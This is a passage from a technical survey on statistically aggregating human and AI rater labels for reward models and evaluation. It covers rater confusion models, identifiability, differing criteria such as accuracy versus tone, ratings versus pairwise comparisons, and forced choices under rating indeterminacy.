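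Two studies lifted this restriction by allowing labels that overlap without either containing the other. Ratings overlap in the same way when one person rates responses for accuracy and another for tone.

### Raters that name several classes

In *Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers*, Yu, Ding and Bach (2022) let each automatic rater output a set of classes. In one of their examples, the classes are horse, tiger, lion and zebra. A stripe detector outputs {tiger, zebra} or {horse, lion}, and a claw detector outputs {tiger, lion} or {horse, zebra}. "Striped" and "clawed" overlap, but each is a union of whole classes, so both rubrics nest in the list of four animals.

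Rater i has an accuracy α_i(k) for each class k, which is the probability that its set contains k when k is the true class. It also has a probability β_i of voting at all. If N of the rater's possible sets contain k and M do not, the model is

P(set g | true class k) = β_i α_i(k) / N if g contains k, and β_i (1 − α_i(k)) / M if it doesn't.

Suppose the four animals are equally common, the stripe detector is right 90% of the time and the claw detector 80%. If an image sets off both, the probability that it shows a tiger is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, compared with 0.18 for a zebra, 0.08 for a lion and 0.02 for a horse.

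Camilleri and Williams gave each rater a confusion matrix over fine labels, but if a rater has used only one coarse rubric, the ratings can identify only sums of the matrix's cells. Yu and colleagues estimate those sums directly. For a rater who marks work as pass or fail when the underlying scale has four grades, their model needs four accuracies instead of 12 error rates. But its estimates for a rater under one rubric don't carry over to another. The model also assumes that a mistaken rater is equally likely to choose any wrong label, so a rater using seven grades would mistake a 7 for a 1 as often as for a 6.

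Yu and colleagues prove that the accuracies are generically identifiable, apart from the names of the classes, if the developer can divide the raters into three groups so that two of the groups can each single out every class. A group can single out a class if there is a choice of one set per rater such that only that class belongs to all the chosen sets. A stripe detector and a claw detector can together single out each of the four animals, so two of each plus any fifth rater are enough. "Generically" means that the result holds for all parameter values except a set that a random draw has zero probability of landing in.

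The same condition covers raters who cut one scale at different points. Suppose three raters each split grades 1 to 4 into two labels, the first between 1 and 2, the second between 2 and 3, and the third between 3 and 4. The labels "2 or better", "below 3" and "below 4" together leave only grade 2, and other combinations isolate the other grades. Two raters at each cutoff plus one more would therefore be enough, although each uses only two labels. Allman and colleagues' result for two-label raters requires only five raters, rather than these seven.

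Yu and colleagues tested the model by writing rules for three text tasks and training a classifier on the inferred labels. The simple count in the table picks the class compatible with the most rules. The figures are percentages of correct classifications.

| Task | Single-class rules only | All rules, simple count | All rules, fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a citation (SciCite) | 78.6 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
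| Type of question (TREC-6) | 67.2 | 67.8 | 85.0 |
| News topic (AG-News) | 79.8 | 78.0 | 85.0 |

The average gain over single-class rules is 8.6 percentage points, but the fitted model also has more rules to work with in that comparison. The model's average gain over the simple count, which uses the same rules, is 8.5 points, mostly because of TREC-6. On SciCite, the model's inferred labels were slightly less accurate than the simple count's (71.5% against 73.2%) before the researchers trained a classifier on them. In a test on images, the model used detectors for visual attributes to identify kinds of object the detectors had not been trained on, with 62.3% accuracy against 52.5% for the simple count. These tests all measure classification, so they don't show whether the raters' estimated accuracies were right.

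### Relations between labels

In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *Creating Training Sets via Weak Indirect Supervision* (2021), the raters never use the target labels. The developer wants to sort images into dogs, wolves, cats and lions, but one rater says "canine" or "feline", another says "domestic" or "wild", and a third says "husky" or "Bengal cat". For each pair of labels, the developer records whether the labels exclude each other, they overlap, the first contains the second, or the second contains the first.

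For each label that some rater uses, the model has a hidden yes-or-no variable for whether the item really deserves that label. One set of weights links these variables to the raters' outputs and so measures accuracy. Another set links them to the target class. The combination "husky but not dog" breaks a containment relation, so the model multiplies its probability by e^(−θ) (0.14 when θ = 2) before rescaling. For overlapping labels, the model raises the probability that they occur together. The developer supplies the kind of relation and the model learns its strength, so this is a softer version of a fixed map of 0s and 1s.

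Some target classes remain impossible to tell apart. If the only relevant label is "dog", which covers both "husky" and "bulldog", the model can swap the two classes without changing how well it fits. Zhang and colleagues prove that two target classes are indistinguishable exactly when they have the same relation to every label the raters use. Adding a rater who recognises "Arctic animals" separates the husky from the bulldog. In preliminary experiments, performance fell by about 10 percentage points when some target classes were indistinguishable.

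Distinguishability is meant to prevent label swapping, so it differs from identifiability up to label swapping. It helps with a problem the mouse model left open. If the only labels are pass and fail, the two passing grades, 3 and 4, have the same relations, so their names can be swapped. A rater who says "excellent" only for grade 4 would distinguish them.

The theorem also assumes that raters are informative, meaning that no target class is compatible with every label a rater gives. A rater who labels tone fails this test when the targets are "accurate" and "inaccurate", because "polite" and "rude" each overlap with both. The relation "overlap" covers both a 10% overlap and a 90% one, so the test would also reject a tone rater whose labels were strongly correlated with accuracy.

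The researchers built 100 random tasks from a document collection and 100 from an image collection. Each task had three target classes and five labels for the raters. Classifiers trained on the model's labels were 72.3% accurate on documents and 58.4% on images. When the model used only whether labels excluded each other, accuracy was 70.7% and 56.6%, so the finer relations added less than two percentage points. They added more in two advertising tasks, where the labels' accuracy rose from 66.3% to 75.8% and from 74.5% to 82.0%.

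*Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2025) allows raters of any type whose errors may depend on one another in unknown ways. It reports an interval for each label's probability instead of a single number. In *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries* (2026), each observation is an item, a random subset of the classes, and a yes-or-no answer about whether the true class is in that subset. Random subsets avoid the problem of every rater dividing the classes at the same point.

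*Disambiguation of Weak Supervision leading to Exponential Convergence rates* (Cabannes, Bach and Rudi, 2021) studies raters whose label sets always contain the true class. Even then the problem is ill-posed, because many assignments of single labels fit the same sets. If half the labels for an image are "feline" and half are "orange with black stripes", the method chooses "tiger", the one label compatible with both. Its guarantee requires exactly one class to appear in every set for a given item, and a 10% error rate breaks that condition. Searching for a consensus label would also be a mistake if the raters judged by different criteria.

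### One scale cut twice, or a grade split in two

If a pass-fail rater's cutoff falls inside grade 3, that rater's rubric still nests within a finer scale divided at every rater's cutoff. With n different cutoffs, that scale has n + 1 grades.

If every grade on an accuracy scale includes both polite and rude responses, no cutoff on that scale can reproduce the labels of someone who rates tone. To restore nesting, the developer has to cross the criteria, dividing each grade of accuracy into a polite class and a rude one. Crossing ten yes-or-no criteria produces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 classes, whereas ten cutoffs on one scale produce 11 grades.

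Raters who differ only in their cutoffs disagree in one direction, so a table of two raters' labels helps distinguish them from raters who judge different criteria. If a pass-fail rater and an excellent-only rater each err 10% of the time and the four grades are equally common, only 7% of responses get both "fail" and "excellent". If the raters judge unrelated criteria that each split the responses evenly, each combination of labels accounts for 25% of responses. The check is less reliable when the criteria are correlated, because the table then looks more like one from two noisy raters using a single scale.

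### Accuracy and tone in a two-class model

Suppose half the responses are accurate and half are polite, independently of each other. Three raters judge accuracy and two judge tone, each with a 10% error rate. Raters with the same rubric then agree 82% of the time, and raters with different rubrics agree 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

A developer who expects a single latent quality might code "accurate" and "polite" as good, code "inaccurate" and "rude" as bad, and fit a two-class Dawid-Skene model. If expectation-maximisation starts from the vote shares and has unlimited data, the estimated accuracies change as follows.

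| Maximisation step | Each accuracy rater | Each tone rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 66% |
| 2 | 82% | 60% |
| 3 | 88% | 53% |
| 4 | 90% | 51% |

The three accuracy raters start with a small advantage because they outnumber the two tone raters. The next round gives them more weight, which moves the inferred classes closer to accuracy and lowers the estimates for the tone raters. The estimates settle at 90% for the accuracy raters and 50% for the tone raters. The model then treats accuracy as the truth and the two tone raters as guessing, even though they are careful. It gives a rude response that all three accuracy raters approve a 99.9% probability of being good, whatever the tone raters say.

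The model fits better when its classes represent accuracy. It then fails to capture only the agreement between the two tone raters, which lowers the log-likelihood by 0.22 per response. If the classes represent tone instead, the model fails to capture the agreement among the three accuracy raters, and the reduction is 0.51. These figures don't measure which criterion matters more. If there were two more tone raters, or if the existing two never made errors, tone would fit better and the accuracy raters would appear to be guessing.

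The developer can easily detect this failure by checking how often the two tone raters agree. Under conditional independence, two raters at chance should agree half the time, but these two agree 82% of the time. An overall reliability score for each rater would hide this agreement, and the developer might dismiss both raters.

### A probabilistic map

One repair is to replace the 0s and 1s in the translation map with probabilities. *The Weak Supervision Landscape* (Poyiadzi, Bacaicoa-Barber and colleagues, 2022) describes many kinds of imperfect label with a matrix of such probabilities, which has a column for each true class and a row for each label a rater might give. If raters may name any set of classes except none or all, k classes produce 2^k − 2 possible labels. Each rater then has 52 free probabilities for four classes and 875 for seven.

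The map for tone is much smaller, but it is useless in the example because half the accurate responses and half the inaccurate ones are polite, which makes both entries for "polite" 0.5. If the developer fixes the map at these values, a tone rater's label doesn't change the probability that a response is accurate. The map does attribute the disagreement to the rubric instead of the raters. But the tone raters' error rates no longer affect the likelihood, so they aren't identifiable, and the model still predicts that the two kinds of rater will agree only half the time.

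A probabilistic map produces overconfidence when the criteria are correlated, which is also when it looks more useful. Suppose 80% of accurate responses are polite and 20% of inaccurate ones are. A tone rater with a 10% error rate then says "polite" for 74% of accurate responses and 26% of inaccurate ones. If two tone raters both say "polite", a model that treats their labels as independent puts the probability of accuracy at 0.89, when it should be 0.79. If ten say "polite", the model puts the probability close to 1, although even certainty that the response is polite would justify only 0.8.

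The error comes from drawing a new random label for every rater. A response is either polite or rude, and all the tone raters see the same response. The model has to draw the tone once per response and let each rater observe it imperfectly, which adds a second latent variable.

### A learned map

The developer could also estimate the map from the labels. A map shared by both tone raters adds two parameters: the probability of "polite" for accurate responses and for inaccurate ones. As long as the classes represent accuracy, both estimates are 0.5, so the learned map is correct but as uninformative as the fixed one.

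In the correlated case, the map still can't be separated from the raters' errors using the labels alone. If a tone rater labels 74% of accurate responses "polite", it may be that 80% are polite and the rater has a 10% error rate, or that 74% are polite and the rater makes no errors. Having raters switch rubrics can expose a wrong map on a single scale, but it doesn't help here because a rater's skill at judging accuracy is a poor predictor of their skill at judging tone.

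Learning from the data is more useful for detecting a missing criterion. The developer could use the pairwise agreement rates of 82% and 50% to sort the five raters into two groups without knowing their rubrics. The developer would still have to read the rubrics to find out what each group was judging, and then add tone to the latent space.

### Crossing the criteria

The third repair uses four classes: accurate and polite, accurate and rude, inaccurate and polite, inaccurate and rude. Both rubrics now nest. With five raters, an ordinary Dawid-Skene model would need 23 parameters, four for each rater and three for the class frequencies. If the developer specifies which criterion each rater judges, two error rates per rater are enough and the total falls to 13. The table of the raters' labels has 31 free numbers, more than either total, but it may still not contain enough information to estimate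 the parameters.

It doesn't. In educational testing, the DINA model infers which skills a student has from right and wrong answers, given a list of the skills that each question requires. Responses can take the place of students, criteria the place of skills, and raters the place of questions. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, of this model, prove that its parameters are identifiable if and only if three conditions hold:

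- For each criterion, some rater judges that criterion alone.
- At least three raters take each criterion into account.
- After one single-criterion rater per criterion is set aside, no two criteria have exactly the same remaining raters.

In the example, only two raters label tone, so a confusion model cannot determine how accurate each one is. If they agree 82% of the time, both may be right 90% of the time, or one may always be right and the other right 82% of the time. On the 18% of responses where they disagree, polite and rude are equally likely in the first case, but in the second the correct label is the one from the rater who is always right.

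A third tone rater would solve the problem. So would a pass-fail rater who passes only responses that are both accurate and polite, because such a rater counts towards both criteria. But too many such raters can also cause a problem. Gu and Xu simulated ten questions, of which two tested one skill each and eight required both skills. This breaks the last condition. With 100,000 simulated students, they found two sets of estimates with exactly the same likelihood. For the two single-skill questions, the estimated chance of a lucky guess was 0.20 for both in one set, which is the true value, and 0.32 and 0.05 in the other.

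Graded labels contain more information than yes-or-no labels, but the developer still needs several raters. According to *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of DINA Models* (2023), each criterion must affect at least two questions. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) proves that a developer who also wants to learn which raters judge which criteria needs more than one rater for every criterion, whatever the error rates.

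Yu and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case, although the five raters meet its condition. One accuracy rater and one tone rater can together isolate each of the four classes, the second pair can do the same, and the third accuracy rater forms the last group. The proof excludes cases where a rater in the last group treats two classes exactly alike, and an accuracy rater who ignores tone does this. The excluded cases are a negligible share of all possible parameters, but they include raters who follow their rubric perfectly. If the third accuracy rater were slightly better at judging polite responses than rude ones, the parameters would become identifiable, but only through that small difference, so estimating them would take a great deal of data.

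| Model of the example | Parameters | What the labels leave undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, fixed probabilistic map | 11 | The tone raters' error rates |
| Two classes, learned map | 13 | How far the map or the raters' errors explain the tone labels |
| Four classes, known criteria | 13 | The tone raters' error rates |
| Four classes, known criteria, third tone rater | 15 | How much each criterion matters |

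If each rater judges only one criterion, the main difficulty in adding criteria is estimating the class frequencies rather than the error rates. Each new criterion doubles the number of classes. It also doubles the number of frequencies to estimate, unless the developer assumes that the criteria are unrelated.

### How much tone is worth

A response's class doesn't determine its score. Suppose a reward is w for being accurate plus 1 − w for being polite. With w = 0.8, an accurate but rude response gets 0.8 and a polite but inaccurate one gets 0.2. With w = 0.3, the scores are 0.3 and 0.7. The likelihood depends on the raters' error rates and the class frequencies but not on w, so every value of w fits the labels equally well. In the example, one random pair in eight consists of an accurate but rude response and a polite but inaccurate one. The value of w determines which of them scores higher,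 and it also changes the score gap in most other pairs.

The simpler methods also implicitly set a weight. The two-class model sets w to 1. Averaging the five raters' labels sets it to 0.6, because three of the five judge accuracy.

The same choice arises in recent work on AI raters. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models the scores from several language models as depending on both true quality and shared confounders, such as a tendency to score long answers higher. The method starts with the inverse covariance matrix of the scores, which shows which raters remain related after accounting for all the others. It splits this matrix into a sparse part, for direct links between a few raters, and a low-rank part, for latent factors that affect many. Across 12 benchmarks, the method reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining scores.

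The method recovers the factors but doesn't identify which one is quality. By default, Zhao and colleagues choose the factor with the strongest shared influence on the raters. If we apply that rule to the covariances in the example and treat both criteria as latent factors, we narrowly choose accuracy, which has a strength of 2.34 against 2.17 for tone. If the tone raters' error rate were 5% instead of 10%, tone's strength would be 4.71 against 2.34 for accuracy, so the method would choose tone and treat accuracy as the confounder. When the default may be wrong, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings instead. *VoirDire* (2026) similarly notes that CARE identifies its factors from the raters' outputs and structural assumptions alone.

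Human ratings of overall quality could supply a weight w, since a person who chooses between an accurate but rude response and a polite but inaccurate one shows which criterion matters more to them. But *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that people choosing a response combine helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity without stating how, and that different people favour different styles. Estimating an average w from everyone's choices would therefore collapse several acceptable answers into one target, which *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns can happen even with methods designed for diverse preferences.

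### How often raters disagree over criteria

*Diverging Preferences* lists ten causes of disagreement between raters. Two of them, length and errors, contributed to many of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The paper counts a pair as diverging if raters preferred different responses, unless every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. One pair can have several causes, so the percentages for the causes add up to more than 100.

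| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
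| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Raters disagreed for reasons other than error on 86% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 76% of those in HelpSteer2. If the samples are representative, these disagreements make up about 34% of all MultiPref pairs and 18% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

These figures are rough. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses, without asking the raters, and agreed only moderately with one another (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). A rater who preferred a short answer once might not do so again, and neither dataset has the repeated judgements needed to check. Some disagreements also have causes other than different criteria, since two raters may apply the same criterion to different tasks when a prompt allows several readings.

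A single scale still could not represent many of the disagreements. One MultiPref prompt is about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. A rater who wants detail and one who wants brevity rank them in opposite orders, so no choice of thresholds can reconcile the two rankings. It is also impractical to give each of the ten causes its own latent variable, because that would create 1,024 classes and each variable would need at least three raters. Most pairs in these datasets have only three to five raters in total.

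A reward model trained on such data is about as confident when raters disagree as when they agree. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model on the majority labels in MultiPref and measured the probability it gave to whichever response it scored higher. The average was 79% for pairs on which raters agreed, 80% for diverging pairs, and 82% for pairs on which raters strongly preferred opposite responses. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 67%, 66% and 69%, but they were still about equal.

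## The same responses rated singly and compared in pairs

Accuracy raters and tone raters use different rubrics, so we should expect some disagreement between them. But two raters can also have the same instructions about quality and differ only in format, with one scoring single responses and the other choosing the better response in each pair. If both formats reflect one latent scale, the rater comparing a pair should usually choose the response that received the higher score.

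In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this on responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open language model. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single responses and, separately, choices between pairs of the same responses, with "equal" as a third option. The instructions for both formats named accuracy, coherence and harmlessness.

GPT-3.5-Turbo judged about 42,000 pairs in both formats, and people on Mechanical Turk judged 500. In the human data, each response's score is the rounded average of three people's ratings, and each pair's preference is the majority choice of three people. The table gives the human results as percentages of the 500 pairs.

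| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Ratings: response 1 higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Ratings: response 2 higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The two formats agree on 40.6% of the pairs. On 45.0%, only one format gives a tie, and on 14.2% they name opposite winners. Two unrelated sets of labels with the same totals would agree on 33%. For GPT-3.5, the formats agree on 42.0%, only one gives a tie on 49.1%, and they name opposite winners on 8.9%. (The paper's introduction swaps the human and AI rates of disagreement.)

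### What coarse labels can explain

Suppose a rating is the response's true quality rounded to a whole number, and a rater who compares two responses calls a tie if their qualities differ by less than half a point. Responses with qualities of 5.6 and 6.4 both get a 6, but the second wins the comparison. Responses with qualities of 5.4 and 5.6 get a 5 and a 6, but the comparison is a tie. A single scale can therefore produce a tie in only the ratings or only the comparison, without any errors. These one-sided ties make up about three-quarters of the disagreements in the human data, so coarse labels could explain at most that share.

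Ratings hid a difference more often than comparisons did (27.5% of pairs against 17.5%), partly because raters used only part of the scale. About 80% of the responses scored above 4, and GPT-3.5 gave mostly 5s and 6s. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found similar bunching in later AI judges, some of which gave even rejected responses average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10. People comparing responses were also told to use the "equal" option sparingly, which probably turned some ties into preferences.

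The same HelpSteer2 raters scored both responses and then compared them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness scores and the strength of preference. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This supports the idea that comparisons reveal differences too small for the rating scale. The correlation is probably inflated, though, because raters had just scored both responses and the researchers discarded outlying labels.

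### Reversals and ordinary disagreement

Rounding ratings can turn a difference in quality into a tie, but it can't rank the worse response higher. In the human data, when single ratings and pairwise comparisons both produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time (14.2 out of 41.5). Random error could produce that rate if raters picked the better response 78% of the time in each format and errors in the two formats were independent.

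Raters also disagree with one another, and with their own earlier choices, within a single format. In *MSBench* (2026), two raters who both named a winner between videos chose different ones 23% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters who repeated their comparisons after three days preferred the same response in 73.9% of cases if they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% if they had called it slightly better.

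Bansal and colleagues' human data can't separate the effect of format from differences between people, because 13 people gave the ratings and 13 others made the comparisons. As a baseline, the paper reports that a fourth person's choices agreed with the majority of the other three 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side gave a tie. Scored the same way, the ratings and the comparisons agree 63.1% of the time (40.6 plus half of 45.0). Changing the format therefore made about as much difference as asking another person to make the same comparison. However, combining three people's judgements on each side cancels some random error, so the formats should have agreed somewhat more than that, and format may still have had some effect.

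The ratings were also noisy enough to produce many reversals. One person's rating differed from the rounded average of three others' by 1.08 points on average. If errors of that size follow a bell curve, two equally good responses would get different rounded averages about 60% of the time, with an average gap of about 1.2 points. The reversed pairs had an average gap of 1.28 points, compared with 1.58 for pairs where both formats gave the same winner. Many of the reversed pairs may therefore have differed little or not at all in quality.

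GPT-3.5 rated the responses singly and also compared them in pairs. Where neither format produced a tie, its preferences were opposite in 38% of pairs. The order of the responses doesn't explain this, because the researchers counted a choice as a tie if it changed when they swapped the responses.

A newer study, *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), had 47 business experts use both formats to judge answers from six recent models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, to 413 tasks. Two experts judged each answer. Each scored it from 1 to 5 on five criteria and also ranked all the answers to the task. The order implied by an expert's scores had a Kendall's τ of 0.77 with that expert's own ranking, but the τ between the two experts' rankings was only 0.34. If we ignore ties, these figures mean that changing the format reversed about 12% of pairs, while changing the expert reversed 33%. The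 12% may be too low, because experts could make their scores and rankings match.

AI judges are much less consistent when the answers are similar. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5-Chat's scores and comparisons agreed on 77.7% of pairs when six models of varying ability had written the answers. When one model had written them all, agreement fell to 41.5%, still the highest of the 13 judges. But GPT-5-Chat changed its verdict on 43.6% of those harder pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, so much of the inconsistency was already present in the comparisons.

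### Whether the formats call on different criteria

Bansal and colleagues asked people to explain their judgements for 50 instructions. One instruction was to write a fill-in-the-blank question, with strict rules on its length and on how often it could use two names. Neither response followed the rules. Raters who compared the responses preferred the second by two to one, and one of them wrote that it "manages to make a riddle out of it". Raters who scored the responses separately gave the first a 4 and the second a 2, mostly because of the broken rules.

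In another case, all three people who compared the responses preferred the more detailed description of a video game series. The people who rated it singly gave it a 4, against 5 for the other response, and one objected that it simply copied the source text. But that 4 was the average of 2, 6 and 4, so people using the same format also disagreed widely about this response.

These explanations suggest that people comparing responses focus on how they differ, while people rating a single response focus on whether it follows the instructions. The evidence is weak, because the examples are few and different people used each format. Even the direction of the effect is unclear. According to the paper's abstract, people rate denser responses higher but prefer accuracy in comparisons, yet in the fill-in-the-blank example, people favoured the denser response when comparing.

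Bansal and colleagues also tried a third format, in which people saw two responses together and rated each from 1 to 7. The preferences implied by these ratings differed from those implied by the single ratings on 58% of pairs. The researchers suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see both responses. To support this, they would need to know how often two sets of single ratings disagree with each other, which they could have estimated by splitting the four ratings they had for each response.

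Experiments that change one feature of a response give better evidence. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) added distracting features that AI judges tend to favour, and found that these swayed pairwise comparisons more than single scores. This is hard to explain as random error, since the features push judgements in a known direction.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test with 51 lawyers. The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal documents at three levels of quality, then had lawyers either compare the documents or score them against a detailed rubric. Comparisons put the documents in the intended order 66.9% of the time, and rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time. The better documents were usually longer, so the researchers regenerated some of the worse ones to make them longer than the better ones. They estimate that about 66% of the original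 comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. The rubric listed specific points to check, while the comparisons asked for an overall preference, so the experiment changed the criteria as well as the format.

Criteria may even change from one comparison to the next. When Feng and colleagues had AI judges write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair of answers, the judges' inconsistency when the answers were swapped fell by 16.1%.

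### Evaluating models in the format used for training

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the choice of format affects which model looks better. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses. They then measured how often these picks beat the answers of OpenAI's DaVinci-003. When people compared the answers directly, the win rate was 33.9% for a random Alpaca response, 39.2% for the ratings model's picks and 45.1% for the comparison model's picks. When people rated each answer singly, the ratings model's picks did slightly better than the comparison model's.

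The table shows the comparison-trained model's lead over the ratings-trained one, in percentage points, in this test and three variations.

| Test | Evaluated by comparison | Evaluated by rating |
|---|---|---|
| People evaluate the picks | +5.9 | −0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 evaluates, with a different base for the reward models | +3.4 | −5.7 |
| The same, with ratings converted to pairs before training | +2.3 | −4.0 |
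| GPT-3.5 evaluates Alpaca models fine-tuned on the picks | +1.3 | −1.0 |

Each reward model does relatively better in its own format. The effect persists when both reward models learn from pairs, so it doesn't come only from the training loss. The smallest leads, including the ratings model's 0.7 points with human evaluators, could easily be due to chance.

Random error in the training labels would tend to weaken a reward model in both evaluations, so the larger crossovers suggest a systematic difference between the formats. This difference could arise even if raters apply the same criteria in both. Suppose model X narrowly beats the reference on 60 of 100 prompts and loses badly on the other 40, while model Y wins clearly on 50 and loses clearly on the rest. Direct comparison gives X a win rate of 60% and Y 50%. If single ratings turn X's narrow wins into ties, worth half a win each, X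 falls to 30% and Y stays at 50%. The two evaluations then favour different models, although both reflect the same latent scale.

A reward model can also train on both formats. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a RewardBench score of 93.0% for a reward model trained on helpfulness ratings and 92.7% for the best one trained only on comparisons. Training on the ratings first and then the comparisons gave 93.7%. This small gain suggests that a reward model can learn from both formats despite their differences.

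### Putting both formats on one scale

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) puts expert judgements of 150 Chinese paintings on a single scale. The paintings were of three types, each judged by five experts, who rated every painting of that type from 1 to 5 and then compared pairs of them after a two-day break. The researchers estimated each painting's quality, q, mainly from the comparisons. They converted it to a score with the formula 1 + 4σ(aq + b), choosing a and b to fit paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on.

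Two ways of estimating q led to the same verdict on 98.5% of pairs. Both used the same comparisons and reference paintings, so this agreement shows that the scores barely depend on the method of calculation, but not that the ratings and comparisons measured the same quality. Each expert also repeated 30 comparisons and 10 ratings, so the data would allow a direct test of whether an expert's ratings and comparisons conflict more often than the expert's inconsistency would predict.

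For preference data, a developer could start with one latent quality θ for each response, thresholds for the ratings, and an interval around zero in which comparisons give a tie. This model allows one-sided ties and predicts that reversals will occur mainly on close pairs. If comparisons also favour longer responses more than ratings do, the developer can replace θ_a − θ_b in the comparison formula with

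θ_a − θ_b + γ(L_a − L_b),

where L is a response's length and γ is the extra weight that comparisons give to length. Estimating γ requires linking items, which here are responses judged in both formats, preferably by the same people. As with the weight on tone, the labels would not show whether the reward should be θ or θ + γL.

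## Forced choices between labels a rater finds equally reasonable

A rater may find two labels equally defensible and still have to pick one, as HelpSteer2's raters did when they compared two responses without the option of a tie. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term "rating indeterminacy" for items with more than one reasonable label. An earlier paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, describes two causes: ambiguity, when an instruction leaves out context such as what a speaker meant, and vagueness, when it relies on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype".

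### From reasonable labels to a single answer

A rater's response set contains every label that the rater considers reasonable for an item. If the question is whether a response is harmful and the labels are yes and no, there are three possible response sets: only yes, only no, or both. An earlier version of the 2025 paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, sets out the full model, which has three parts for each item:

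- θ is the share of people who would settle on each response set if they rated carefully.
- The error matrix E gives the probability that a rater with one response set reports another, for example by overlooking a label.
- The forced-choice matrix F gives the probability that a rater who reports a given response set picks each single label.

If O is the share of raters who give each label, then

O = F(Eθ).

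Like a confusion matrix, E and F link something unobserved to what a rater reports. But a confusion matrix assumes each item has one true label, while θ describes what different people think, so two careful raters can have different response sets without either being wrong.

Suppose 30% of raters accept only yes, 30% accept only no, and 40% accept both. If nobody makes errors and the raters who accept both choose evenly, the share of yes answers is

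1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

Errors change the response sets before raters choose a label. If a quarter of the raters who accept both labels overlook yes, the reported response sets become 30% only yes, 40% only no and 30% both, and the share of yes answers falls to 45%.

### Two populations with the same answers

A population with no undecided raters, in which half accept only yes and half accept only no, also gives 50% yes answers. Adding raters would make the 50% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which population produced it.

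The problem remains even if the developer knows exactly how undecided raters choose. F has a row for each of the two labels and a column for each of the three response sets. The column for "both" is the average of the other two, so F has no inverse. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, without rater errors, forced choices identify the response sets only if every possible response set has its own label. Five grades allow up to 31 response sets, and seven allow up to 127.

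This is also a failure of nesting if we treat the response sets as the fine labels, because a forced choice splits one of them, "both", between yes and no.

When half the raters in a forced choice call a response harmful, the share of people who would accept that label could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Suppose a developer removes any response for which at least 60% of people would accept the label "harmful". Given the same even split in answers, the developer should remove the response if 70% would accept the label but keep it if only 50% would.

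Asking the same people again can help distinguish the two populations. If undecided raters choose afresh each time, 20% of the first population will change their answer and nobody in the second will. But careless raters also change their answers, and undecided raters who always say yes never do.

### When a habit looks like a preference

Suppose that the undecided raters in the first population say yes 90% of the time. The share of yes answers rises to 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 66%, although nobody's opinion has changed. A developer who still assumes that undecided raters split evenly would conclude that 46% of people accept only yes and 14% accept only no, as if 16% of the population had switched from accepting only no to accepting only yes.

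The same thing happens when the two labels are "A is better" and "B is better". The Bradley-Terry formula gives the responses equal scores if A gets 50% of the choices, and scores A 0.66 higher if A gets 66%. The undecided raters may have picked A only because it came first, but a reward model trained on their choices would treat A as the better response.

When raters who accept either response are forced to choose and split evenly, they shrink the measured gap between the responses without favouring either one. If 50% of raters accept only A, 10% accept only B and 40% accept either, then 70% choose A, a gap of 0.85 in log-odds. Among the raters who accept only one response, 83% choose A and the gap is 1.61.

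*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) simulates people who must choose even when they are indifferent or conflicted. Choosing at random did not bias the learned preference weights in either direction, but other habits of choosing did. However, the loss from using the biased weights was small when averaged over random decisions.

Researchers comparing people with language models sometimes assume that neutral raters would split evenly between the options. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had 550 people choose between two actions in various scenarios and counted each "neutral" answer as half a vote for each action. The models had no neutral option, so a model that found both actions reasonable but always picked the same one would appear to have a disposition that people lack.

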